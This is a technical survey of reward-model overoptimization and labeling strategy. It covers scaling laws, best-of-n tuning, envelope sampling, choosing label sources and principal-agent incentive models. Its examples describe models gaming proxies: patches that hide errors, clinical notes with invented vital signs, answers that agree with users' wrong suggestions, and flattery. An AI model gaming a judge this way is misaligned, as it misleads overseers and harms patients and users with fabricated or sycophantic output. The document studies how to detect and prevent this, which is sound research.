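Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question of data by treating optimization as a choice from a long list. The list contains every possible response, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting model picks a relevant response without regard to its reward. The trained model can use the comparisons, but can move only K nats from the starting model on average. Its expected gain in gold reward is then at most

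σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

One of the proof's two limits comes from the KL divergence. The reward of the starting model's choice is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Raising its mean by g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the expected value of each of those is just the average. The trained model can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses that were compared. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

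Optimizing beyond about ln(pM) nats therefore can't increase the maximum gain. The table uses this approximation, which lowers the maximum by less than 0.2σ. The table also gives the number of candidates at which best-of-n reaches the limit.

| Effective comparisons (pM) | Useful KL divergence | Equivalent best-of-n | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 2,700 | 3.7σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 nats | 270,000 | 4.8σ |
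| 10,000,000 | 16.1 nats | 27 million | 5.7σ |

Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only 1.1σ. A developer can't use the formula to choose K from scratch, because p represents how well labels for some prompts apply to others, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The formula is more useful for adjusting a K that already works. A developer who collects ten times as many labels should raise K by about 2.3 nats.

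Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking if the labels are correct. The trained model then draws about e^K of the relevant responses and picks the highest-ranked one. When p is fixed and M is very large, this method achieves at least 71% of the maximum gain.

In this construction, excess optimization neither raises nor lowers the gold reward, because each response's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the labels. This score is the posterior mean, which corrects the optimizer's curse. Real reward models don't provide exact posterior means, so the gold reward can fall as well as level off.

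### Why noise changes the constant and not the law

Noisy labels have the same upper limit on gain as perfect ones, because the argument for that limit would hold even for a developer who knew the exact reward of every compared response. Noise can only change how much of the possible gain the developer achieves.

Aouad and colleagues assume that a labeler prefers response i to response j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/τ)), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the gold rewards and τ is the amount of noise. They rank responses by the share of comparisons each wins. Labeling errors average out when each response is compared with many others, and the gain still grows with √min{K, ln(p√(2M))}. With a finite number of labels, noise lowers the guaranteed multiple of this quantity by an amount that depends on τ/σ. As K and the number of labels grow, the guarantee approaches the one for perfect labels.

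Suppose τ = σ, so that about 27% of labels on random pairs are wrong. Comparing every pair among 1,000 responses takes 499,500 comparisons, and the noise then leaves an uncertainty of about 0.14σ in the quality of the best response. That response is about 3.2σ above average, so the noise causes little loss. The general proof gives a much higher estimate of the loss, which falls below σ only at around 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The proof therefore establishes the form of the law, but experiments are needed to measure this loss with realistic amounts of data.

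More labels don't recover the gain lost to bias. If a judge's scores correlate 0.8 with the target and their errors are normal and unrelated to quality, optimizing against them yields at most 0.8 of the possible gain. With 100,000 effective comparisons, that is 0.8 × 4.8σ, or about 3.8σ. Unbiased reviewers could match this with about 1,600 effective comparisons if noise didn't reduce their gain, or about 9,000 if noise reduced it by 10%.

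At 20 times the judge's price per label, the reviewers would cost about a third as much as the judge in the first case and nearly twice as much in the second. But their relative cost falls as the dataset grows. Even with the 10% loss, the reviewers would need only about 340,000 comparisons to match 10 million of the judge's, and would cost about two-thirds as much. These figures are only a rough guide because the maximum gain may not be achievable, but they suggest that valid labels become better value as optimization gets stronger.

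Real preference labels contain many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used human preference dataset, are noisy. Many of these errors may not be random. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value emotional validation and so prefer a worse answer. It proposes adding a few clean labels to correct such errors.

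### Tests with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used it to compare 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts about coding, mathematics and other topics. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts.

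With the smallest proxy and perfect labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for a fit in M. For the two larger proxies, the fit in √(ln M) explained 98.9% and 97.2%. The results were nearly the same when best-of-n was replaced with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing outputs instead of training a model.

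They repeated the tests on the two smaller proxies with random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The same formula then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. They suggest that the pattern takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy. These figures show that the gains kept growing in the predicted way, but not how much the noise reduced them, because the height and slope of each line were free to change.

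The experiments rule out growth as fast as √M, but they provide weaker evidence for √(ln M) over ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M explained 99.0% of the variation with perfect labels, almost as much as √(ln M), and fit slightly better than √(ln M) with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with perfect labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better. Under either formula, a tenfold increase in labels brings a developer a modest gain.

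### Stopping before the gold reward falls

Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer can do only with valid measurements. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose n using a limited set of such measurements, an approach the paper calls *hedging*.

They prove that as the number of candidates, n, increases, the expected true reward has at most one turning point. Suppose u is an output's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and its true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). The true reward is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the 100th. On a scale where the best possible output scores 1, the expected true reward of best-of-n is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. Their method, HedgeTune, uses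 outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which the expected true reward stops rising.

The company can calibrate every n from one batch of reviewed patches, using an estimator that OpenAI describes. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 patches for a bug and the tests rank them. A random group of 64 includes the top-ranked patch 6.4% of the time, and the tests always select it when it is there, so it gets 6.4% of the weight in the estimate for n = 64. The 100 top-ranked patches together get about 99.9%. The estimate is about as precise as an average of 31 reviews, so noise of 10 points per review falls to about 1.8 points, and averaging over several bugs reduces it further. The company can therefore use reviews to decide when to stop selecting by the tests, even if the reviews are too noisy for choosing individual patches.

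Khalaf and colleagues also consider softer forms of selection. *Soft best-of-n* picks among n outputs at random, favoring those with higher scores. One parameter sets how strongly it favors them, from not at all to always picking the best, as ordinary best-of-n does. *Best-of-Poisson* draws the number of candidates at random, then picks the best. It closely approximates the ideal tradeoff between proxy reward and KL divergence, with an excess divergence of at most about 0.007 nats.

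They tested these methods with a gold reward model and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either perfect labels or 25% random errors. Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. In those cases, a well-chosen soft best-of-n reached the same peak gold reward as best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n increased. In some runs, the gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select. In others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. Because the results varied this much, a developer can't safely choose n from the number of labels alone.

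The best n also depends on how rare good outputs are. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the expected shortfall from the best achievable quality is at most

C/n + ε√n,

where C is larger when good outputs are rarer and ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting model's outputs. More candidates make it likelier that a good output is among them, but also that a badly overrated one is. The bound is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). If ε² falls in proportion to the number of labels, eight times as many labels justify only twice as many candidates. The law of Aouad and colleagues would allow up to eight times as many. Huang's bound is the more cautious because it covers the worst case, but in both results the allowed KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the labels.

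Changing the selection rule can also reduce the harm from a large n. Huang and colleagues choose each output with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, which limits the influence of any one extreme score. They prove a lower bound on expected quality under this rule that holds for any number of candidates.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score. The penalty is the prediction error of a second network, trained on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and it requires no new labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy when selecting answers by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike those used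 to train the penalty, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty added. Selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1% with 512 candidates, so including the reward model's score lowered accuracy there.

### Fresh labels in several rounds

Aouad and colleagues' law assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. A developer can also collect new labels on the outputs that training produces and then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula for reinforcement learning that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds would add βd ln k to the gold reward, if α and β stayed the same. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

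In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found a similar pattern over four rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold reward turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. After four, it stayed positive even at high divergences, though most methods gained little after the third. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest. Restarting optimization from the original model each round was safest, because an overoptimized model was hard to repair.

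### When the gold reward is itself a model

The main objection to these experiments is that their gold reward usually comes from another reward model, not from people. The proxy and gold models may share errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. If they do, the gold reward keeps rising after people would say the outputs are getting worse, so the experiments understate overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats its tests with feedback from GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, but GPT-4.1 nano is also a model, so the same objection applies.

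The rise and fall doesn't depend on a gold model. People saw it in the summarization experiment of 2020, and Yu and colleagues measured it with answers that were either right or wrong. The evidence for the law linking labels to KL divergence is weaker. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested it with human labels or by training a model against the proxy. Their gold rewards also weren't normally distributed. On four prompts they examined, the rewards were skewed toward low values, which may mean extremely good responses are rarer than the theory assumes.

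Gao and colleagues also note that their experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. This second gap is small when the labels are noisy but valid, so the curves are a reasonable guide for a developer who has such labels. If the labels are cheap and biased, performance on what people want can start to fall while the gold reward in such an experiment is still rising.

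## Which outputs to label, and when to switch to a better source

The same number of valid labels can produce very different training results, depending on which outputs developers label and when they pay for the labels. Developers often label typical outputs of the current model and use one source of scores throughout training, and both habits can waste much of the budget.

### Rare errors and random labels

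Suppose 0.5% of the coding assistant's patches hide an error message without fixing the fault. Such a patch deserves 1 point less than an ordinary patch, but the judge gives it 1 point more. Over random patches the judge looks accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.005 × 2² = 0.02. A random sample of 100 labeled patches has a 61% chance of including none of these bad patches.

Training makes the rare bad patch common. Under the usual KL penalty, each output's probability in the ideal trained model is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × score), where β is the optimization pressure, the inverse of the penalty's weight. At β = 8, a 1-point score advantage multiplies the bad patch's odds by about 3,000, which raises its share from 0.5% to 94%.

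Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a general formula for which errors matter. Let u be an output's percentile on the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be the true quality percentile of the outputs the judge places there. If the judge's score depends only on true quality, the trained model's average quality is

∫ q(u)·exp(βu) du / ∫ exp(βu) du.

The KL divergence depends only on β, so the formula can fairly compare judges that make different mistakes. The table applies it to a perfect judge, one that reverses the order of the worse half of outputs, and one that reverses the order of the better half. The starting model's average percentile is 50.

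| Pressure (β) | KL divergence | Perfect judge | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 nats | 66 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.65 nats | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| 20 | 2.0 nats | 95 | 95 | 55 |

At β = 20, mistakes among good outputs remove almost all of the gain, but those among poor outputs don't reduce it. Labels are therefore most useful on outputs that the judge scores highly, including poor ones it has overrated.

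Good outputs are rare in a weak model's samples, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) for each prompt, then compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. In healthcare, a model trained with the initial rubrics beat a stronger reference model 21.7% of the time. Refining each rubric with a pair of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised this win rate to 22.4%, and a pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 26.5%. Four pairs from several strong models raised it to 34.4%, and performance started to fall much later in training.

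GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these win rates may partly reflect its biases. But scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on HealthBench, a benchmark whose rubrics come from experts. However, adding 5,000 outputs from stronger models to an ordinary reward model's training data did not help, perhaps because the reward model learned superficial features of those models' writing.

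### Envelope sampling

A developer can also look for the judge's errors in the outputs that training is likely to produce. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a protocol with three steps:

1. Choose a distribution of outputs, draw n of them and have experts label them.
2. Use the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
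3. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

They measure the result by its *regret*, the shortfall in the training objective compared with training on the true reward, and prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × V.

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the labeling distribution. A constant error adds nothing to V and does no harm. C is the largest factor by which any output is more common in a model that training could produce than in the labeling distribution. The models considered are those trained on the corrected judge, on the true reward, or on any mixture of the two.

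In the patch example, before any correction, random labeling gives a V of only 0.02, but C is 0.94/0.005, or nearly 190. If half of the labels went to the bad patches instead, C would be about 2. With random labeling, the bound is about 15 while the actual regret is about 1.5, so the bound is more useful for choosing what to label than for predicting the loss.

Nobody knows the true reward in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward close enough to the judge's. For each output, they find the highest probability that training on any of these rewards could give it. The *envelope* is the distribution proportional to these probabilities, and it minimizes the worst-case C.

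The calculation starts from a model trained against the uncorrected judge. Suppose this judge-optimized model gives an output probability s. Raising that output's score by σ multiplies its odds by exp(βσ), so its highest probability is

s / (s + (1 − s)·exp(−βσ)), where σ = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S).

M is the assumed standard deviation of the judge's error, and S is the largest allowed difference in that error between two outputs. With β = 4, M = 1.5 and S = 3, outputs with probabilities of 99% and 1% both get a highest probability of nearly 1, so the envelope includes them about equally often.

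The developer samples from the envelope by drawing outputs from the judge-optimized model and keeping the rarer ones with a higher probability. This requires an extra training run solely to expose errors. When βS is large, the developer may also have to discard hundreds of thousands of outputs for each one kept. Training with a bonus for rare outputs avoids this, but nobody has demonstrated that method on full-size language models.

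The method assumes that the truth lies within M and S of the judge, which a developer usually can't verify. Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend setting M near the judge's typical error on the judge-optimized model's outputs, but measuring that error also takes some labels.

### Eight clinical notes

In the main experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, whether or not the transcript contained them. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note invented a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and figures for three other vital signs, and the judge gave it full marks.

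GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, labeled eight notes in place of physicians. Another model then used those labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
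| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Only 1.6% of typical notes had this fault, so a random sample of eight would include an example about 12% of the time. The rubrics written from typical notes discouraged invention, but too weakly. In one run, a note with some invented vital signs could score 1 out of 2 for that section, while a note that left it empty scored 0. Envelope labels led to rubrics that gave zero for any invented value.

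The advantage depended on how long training lasted. After 32 updates, the two methods gave almost identical results, with 0.5% of notes in each group containing three or more invented values. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure runs from 4.7% to 42.2%, but the same method did better in all three runs.

The reference model may share biases with the judge, but this matters less for invented vital signs than for overall quality, because anyone can check vital signs against the transcript. An earlier single run with different models throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference, gave rates of 17.4% after ordinary labeling and 0.2% after envelope sampling.

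Real physicians would also add noise, which the theory leaves out. Because of this noise, a handful of labels can correct only large errors. One review with 10 points of noise can reveal that the judge overrates a note by 50 points, but detecting a 5-point overrating would take many reviews of similar notes.

In the second experiment, a model answered 58 trivia questions, each with two possible answers, after a user had suggested the wrong one. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. Labeling 256 typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while labeling 256 answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Covering all 116 possible answers took more than 14,000 draws from the ordinary model, compared with 450 from the envelope.

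Those counts include repeated draws of the same answer, which a developer wouldn't label twice. With 58 distinct labels, the error rates were 36.9% and 19.4%, and with all 116 both methods reached 0.06%. Envelope sampling still helps, but by less than it appears to when repeated draws are counted. A developer with so few possible answers could label them all, but that is impossible with open-ended text, where the main difficulty is finding the bad outputs.

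### Labeling the judge-optimized model's own outputs

A simpler method is to train against the judge, then label a random sample of the resulting outputs. In the clinical task, this worked at least as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary labeling. The two better methods labeled 17 of the same 24 notes, so the reweighting could make little difference.

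Reweighting helps when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation, the judge gave four rare, equally bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The judge-optimized model produced almost only the first, so labels on its outputs corrected that error, but the next round of training could still exploit the other three. With 64 labels, the envelope removed at least 3.7 of the 4.0 units of regret. Reweighting also helps when the judge underrates good typical outputs, because the judge-optimized model stops producing them and its samples no longer reveal the mistake.

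Retraining the reward model over several rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did, finds such errors one after another. Envelope sampling replaces those rounds with one broader search. It also restarts from the original model, the option Wolf and colleagues found safest. However, the corrected judge may have new errors that only a further round would expose. A sensible compromise is to use the envelope for the first round, then label a small sample of the newly trained model's outputs before releasing it.

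### Informative comparisons can unbalance a judge's errors

Developers who use a judge to label pairs of outputs often select the pairs that seem most informative. This can bring back errors that calibration had balanced out. Suppose the judge favors long answers by 10 points on coding prompts and penalizes them by 10 points on writing prompts. With equal numbers of coding and writing pairs, the errors cancel. If 80% of the selected pairs come from coding prompts, the judge favors long answers by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average, and the reward model learns that preference.

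Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the human reward and the judge's deviation from it together, and choose pairs that help separate the two. In the simplest case, the useful information in a set of judge labels is

A − C²/D,

where A is the information about the human reward if the judge's deviation were known, D is the information about the deviation, and C measures how far the two overlap. If A and D are both 10 and C is 9, only 1.9 remains. Pairs that look very informative may therefore be nearly useless, because the labels could reflect either human preferences or the judge's bias. The method also gives priority to the errors that would most change the trained model.

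This method reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with the same design without the bias adjustment, in tests on Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges and 15 combinations of human and judge budgets. Regret here is the loss from optimizing the learned reward instead of a reference fitted to human preferences. Accuracy in predicting individual human choices hardly changed (58.27% against 58.21%), partly because those choices are noisy.

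The method needs labels to learn a good description of how the judge deviates from people. Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which they did not count in their budgets of at most 512 human labels. In their simulations, the adjusted method did worse than the unadjusted one when there was little earlier data, about the same when the earlier sample was as large as the new one, and better when it was twice as large. A developer starting with a new judge should probably choose pairs at random until there are enough comparisons with both kinds of label.

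### When accuracy becomes worth paying for

The second way to get more from a labeling budget is to save the expensive labels for later versions. In the coding example, the tests' bias has a standard deviation of 2 points across versions. If two early versions differ by 10 points in quality, the tests identify the better one more than 99.9% of the time, so reviews add almost no information. If two late versions differ by 1 point, the tests identify the better one only 64% of the time, while 100 reviews of each version identify it 76% of the time.

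Gupta and Li (2026), in *When is a better LLM worth paying for?*, turn this idea into a rule for training. Training moves step by step toward the settings that minimize a loss, using the loss's slope, or *gradient*. A cheap but biased source of data gives a gradient with a persistent error b. If the loss has curvature μ, the true gradient at distance x from the best settings is μx, so training on the cheap source stops where μx + b = 0, at a distance b/μ from the best settings. The cheap source therefore helps while the remaining distance is much larger than b/μ, and no amount of its data helps after that.

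Gupta and Li divide training into stages, each of which halves the squared distance R². A source is usable in a stage only if its bias is at most about 0.024 × μR. The developer then picks the usable source with the lowest total cost, which is the price per data point multiplied by the number of points needed. The number of points needed is constant at first and grows in proportion to 1/R² once noise becomes the main obstacle, so less noisy sources gain an advantage as training proceeds.

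The same comparison gives the most that a developer should pay for a source at each stage, its *break-even price*:

break-even price = lowest total cost among the other usable sources / number of points this source needs.

When noise is the main obstacle for both sources, a source's break-even price is the alternative's price multiplied by the ratio of the alternative's noise variance to the source's own. A source with half the noise variance of a $1 alternative is worth $2. If the $1 alternative becomes too biased to use, the break-even price jumps to a level set by the next cheapest source.

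Gupta and Li tested the rule by hiding 10% of the entries in a hiring dataset and having language models fill them in. They fitted a linear regression to the completed data to predict programming scores. They used a looser limit on bias than the theory requires, treating a source as usable as long as its measured bias was at most half of R, with μ set to 1.

| Source of the missing values | Price for the whole dataset | Bias | Usable down to R of | Chosen |
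|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, short prompt | $0.17 | 3.95 | 7.9 | First |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, longer prompt | $0.19 | 2.87 | 5.7 | Second |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.82 | 2.31 | 4.6 | Third |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.16 | 2.37 | 4.7 | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.42 | 2.01 | 4.0 | Never |
| Average of Haiku and Sonnet | $4.58 | 1.86 | 3.7 | Fourth |

Following this path cost about $72, compared with about $240 for using the most accurate source throughout. Sonnet 5 was never worth its price, because Luna had slightly less bias and similar noise for much less money. Late in training, Sonnet's break-even price was about $0.82. If its bias had been just below 2.01, the only other source accurate enough would have been the $4.58 average, and Sonnet's break-even price would have been about $4.54.

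The saving depends heavily on how the developer pays. Gupta and Li charged for a row of data every time training used it, so the $240 is equivalent to buying the whole dataset about 52 times. A company that bought each completed dataset once and reused it would pay $4.58 for the most accurate one and $5.75 for the four on the switching path, so switching would cost more. The per-use price better describes reinforcement learning with human reviews, where each new output needs a new review.

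The saving also varied with the share of missing entries. With 40% missing, switching sources cost about $11.50, compared with $30 for the best single source. Switching did not save a significant amount when 20% were missing, because one cheap source was accurate enough throughout.

### Occasional trusted checks

The rule requires knowing each source's bias, which Gupta and Li measured using complete data that a real developer wouldn't have. When the biases are unknown, they propose training with the cheapest source for a while, then paying for a trusted gradient to check its progress. The distance to the best settings is at most 2/μ times that gradient's size, so a small enough gradient proves that training has made the expected progress. If several attempts with a source fail the check, the developer keeps the progress already confirmed and drops that source for good.

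Frequent checks are expensive, but rare ones let a bad source waste more training. With k sources, the extra cost is roughly k × (spending between checks) + (price of a check) × (total training cost) / (spending between checks). This is smallest when

spending between checks = √(price of a check × total training cost / k).

With nine sources, $1 checks and a training cost of about $72, the formula gives about $2.80, which is about twice the best value in the experiment, $1.40. With more missing data, the formula gave half the best value. The total cost was still higher than when switching with known biases, especially near the end, when sources failed more often.

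Gupta and Li assume an exact check and leave noisy ones to future work. For the coding assistant, the nearest equivalent is a batch of new reviews comparing the current version with the last one that passed. With 10 points of noise per review, 100 reviews of each version measure the change in quality with a standard error of 1.4 points. A batch of that size can detect a serious decline but can't confirm a gain of 1 point, so the later checks need larger batches.

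### Label early to fix the judge, and late to refine the model

Envelope sampling requires valid labels before the main training run, while Gupta and Li recommend increasing accuracy late. These approaches are compatible because a few early labels reveal large errors that would send training in the wrong direction, and many later labels resolve differences too small for the judge to detect.

Gupta and Li's rule makes the early labels necessary, because it allows a cheap source early on only if the source's bias is small compared with the distance still to go. A judge that gives full marks to notes with invented vital signs may have a small average error on typical notes, but it fails this condition on the notes that training will produce.

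Early mistakes are also harder to undo in a language model than in Gupta and Li's setting. They assume a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. If training on a biased source moves the model away from that point, a better source can always bring it back, and the developer loses only money. Language models have no such guarantee, and Wolf and colleagues found that an overoptimized model was hard to repair. No one can calculate a language model's distance from the best settings either, so the numerical thresholds don't apply, although the order from cheap sources to accurate ones probably does.

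A developer with a fixed number of reviews could use a small share of them on outputs from a short run of training against the judge, and on some random outputs to measure the judge's average error. The developer can then correct the judge, restart from the original model, and train on the judge's scores, saving a checkpoint whenever a batch of reviews confirms that quality has improved. When the reviews stop confirming improvement, the developer should return to the last checkpoint and use the remaining reviews on new outputs from it.

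## Incentives: when the system being scored responds to the weights

Strong selection on a proxy can favor outputs that benefit from its errors, even when those outputs are finished and can't respond to the score. In training, the weights on each measure also change what the system learns to do. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which an employer (the *principal*) ties pay to imperfect measures of performance and a worker (the *agent*) decides where to put effort.

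### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests.

In the model, a worker's pay is a fixed wage plus a weighted sum of the measures. A larger weight on a measure leads the worker to put in more effort, but it also makes pay depend more on noise, and a risk-averse worker demands compensation for that. For a weight w, this compensation is ½kw², where k is the worker's risk aversion multiplied by the noise variance.

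Suppose that basic skills and creative thinking are equally valuable, but the school can measure only basic skills. Teachers do some of both without extra pay. Each unit of effort on one task raises the cost of a further unit on that task by 1 and on the other task by c. The best weight on test scores is then

(1 − c) / (1 + k(1 − c²)).

If the tasks don't compete (c = 0), noise is the only reason to lower the weight. At c = 0.5, the best weight is only 0.5 even if the tests have no noise. At c = 1, any extra effort on one task is taken from the other, and the best weight is zero.

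When a homeowner hires a builder, finishing on time is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and that the builder will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks. The builder would then respond to any bonus for speed by putting all of that effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in their linear model has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

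A language model that already writes readable code resembles this builder. If a developer can't measure readability and training on tests reduces it, it may be best to train on tests only lightly or not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can restrict what workers do when they can't reward it accurately, and a KL penalty restricts a model in a similar way.

### Distortion and noise are separate problems

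George Baker's papers of 1992 and 2002 separate a measure's noise from its *distortion*, the tendency to reward the wrong mix of effort. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, set out the geometry that Baker used. One vector lists how much each kind of effort adds to the target, and another lists how much it adds to the measure. If the vectors have lengths T and M and the angle between them is θ, the best weight on the measure is

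T × M × cos θ / (M² + k).

Suppose useful work adds 1 to both the target and the proxy, while padding adds 1 to the proxy alone. The target's vector is then (1, 0) and the proxy's is (1, 1), and the angle θ between them is 45 degrees. A noiseless proxy used alone can achieve at most cos²θ of the greatest possible gain, which is half in this case. If padding adds 3 to the proxy, the angle is 72 degrees and the share is only 10%. Because these limits already assume a noiseless proxy, making the proxy more precise can't raise them.

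You can't infer this angle from the correlation between proxy and target in old data, because the proxy may track the target almost perfectly when nobody has had a reason to pad. Baker used this idea to explain why a school might give standardized tests but not pay teachers by the results, since the scores are informative partly because nobody's pay depends on them.

Accounting researchers, following Feltham and Xie (1994), call a measure *congruent* if it reflects a worker's contribution without distortion. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, show that the best weights balance the overall measure's congruity against the risk it imposes on the worker. Two distorted proxies can therefore be useful together. If padding raises one by as much as it lowers the other, weighting them equally removes the incentive to pad.

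### A model with one proxy and one valid measure

A small model gives the best weights for a proxy that a system can game and a valid measure that it can't. The assistant puts effort a into real improvement and effort m into gaming. The target is a, the valid measure is a plus noise, and the proxy is a + gm, where g is the strength of gaming. The score has weight p on the proxy and v on the valid measure. Effort costs ½a² + ½m², so the assistant maximizes

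(p + v)a + pgm − ½a² − ½m².

The solution is a = p + v and m = gp. Both weights encourage real effort, but only the proxy's weight encourages gaming. If noise costs ½kv², the developer's net gain is

(p + v) − ½(p + v)² − ½g²p² − ½kv².

The first two terms depend only on the total weight. For any given total, the best split is the one that minimizes g²p² + kv², which requires g²p = kv. The proxy's share of the total weight is therefore

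k / (k + g²).

The best total weight is 1/(1 + h), where h = kg²/(k + g²), and the net gain is half that weight. Without gaming or noise, the gain would be 0.5. The table uses k = 0.25.

| Gaming strength (g²) | Proxy's share | Gain, blend | Gain, valid measure alone | Gain, proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.467 | 0.400 | 0.455 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
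| 9 | 3% | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.050 |

Blending helps most when g² equals k, that is, when the two measures are equally good. At g² = 9, replacing the proxy completely loses only 0.002 compared with blending, so the proxy is hardly worth maintaining.

The formula is the same as the one for estimating an assistant's quality, except that g² replaces the variance of the proxy's bias. A developer can measure that variance on existing outputs but can measure g only after a system has trained on the proxy.

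A developer who is unsure how much gaming to expect should lean toward the valid measure, because underestimating gaming does much more harm than overestimating it. If the developer assumes g² = 0.25 and it is really 9, the net gain is −0.42, which is worse than not training. If the developer assumes 9 and it is really 0.25, the net gain is 0.404, only 0.04 below the best possible.

In this model the proxy always gets some weight, because gaming does no harm beyond wasting effort, and a small amount of gaming wastes very little. This changes if gaming also damages the target, as flattery did when OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training reward. If each unit of gaming lowers the target by d, the proxy should get no weight once dg reaches k/(1 + k). With k = 0.25 and g = 1, that happens at d = 0.2, when a unit of gaming undoes a fifth of a unit of real effort.

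### Committing to use less of the data

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies a decision maker who wants accurate estimates and doesn't care about wasted effort. A search engine, for example, estimates a website's quality from its text, which the owner can adjust to raise the site's ranking. Each site's observed score is its quality plus the product of the owner's gaming ability and the weight the engine puts on the score. Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a variance of 1.

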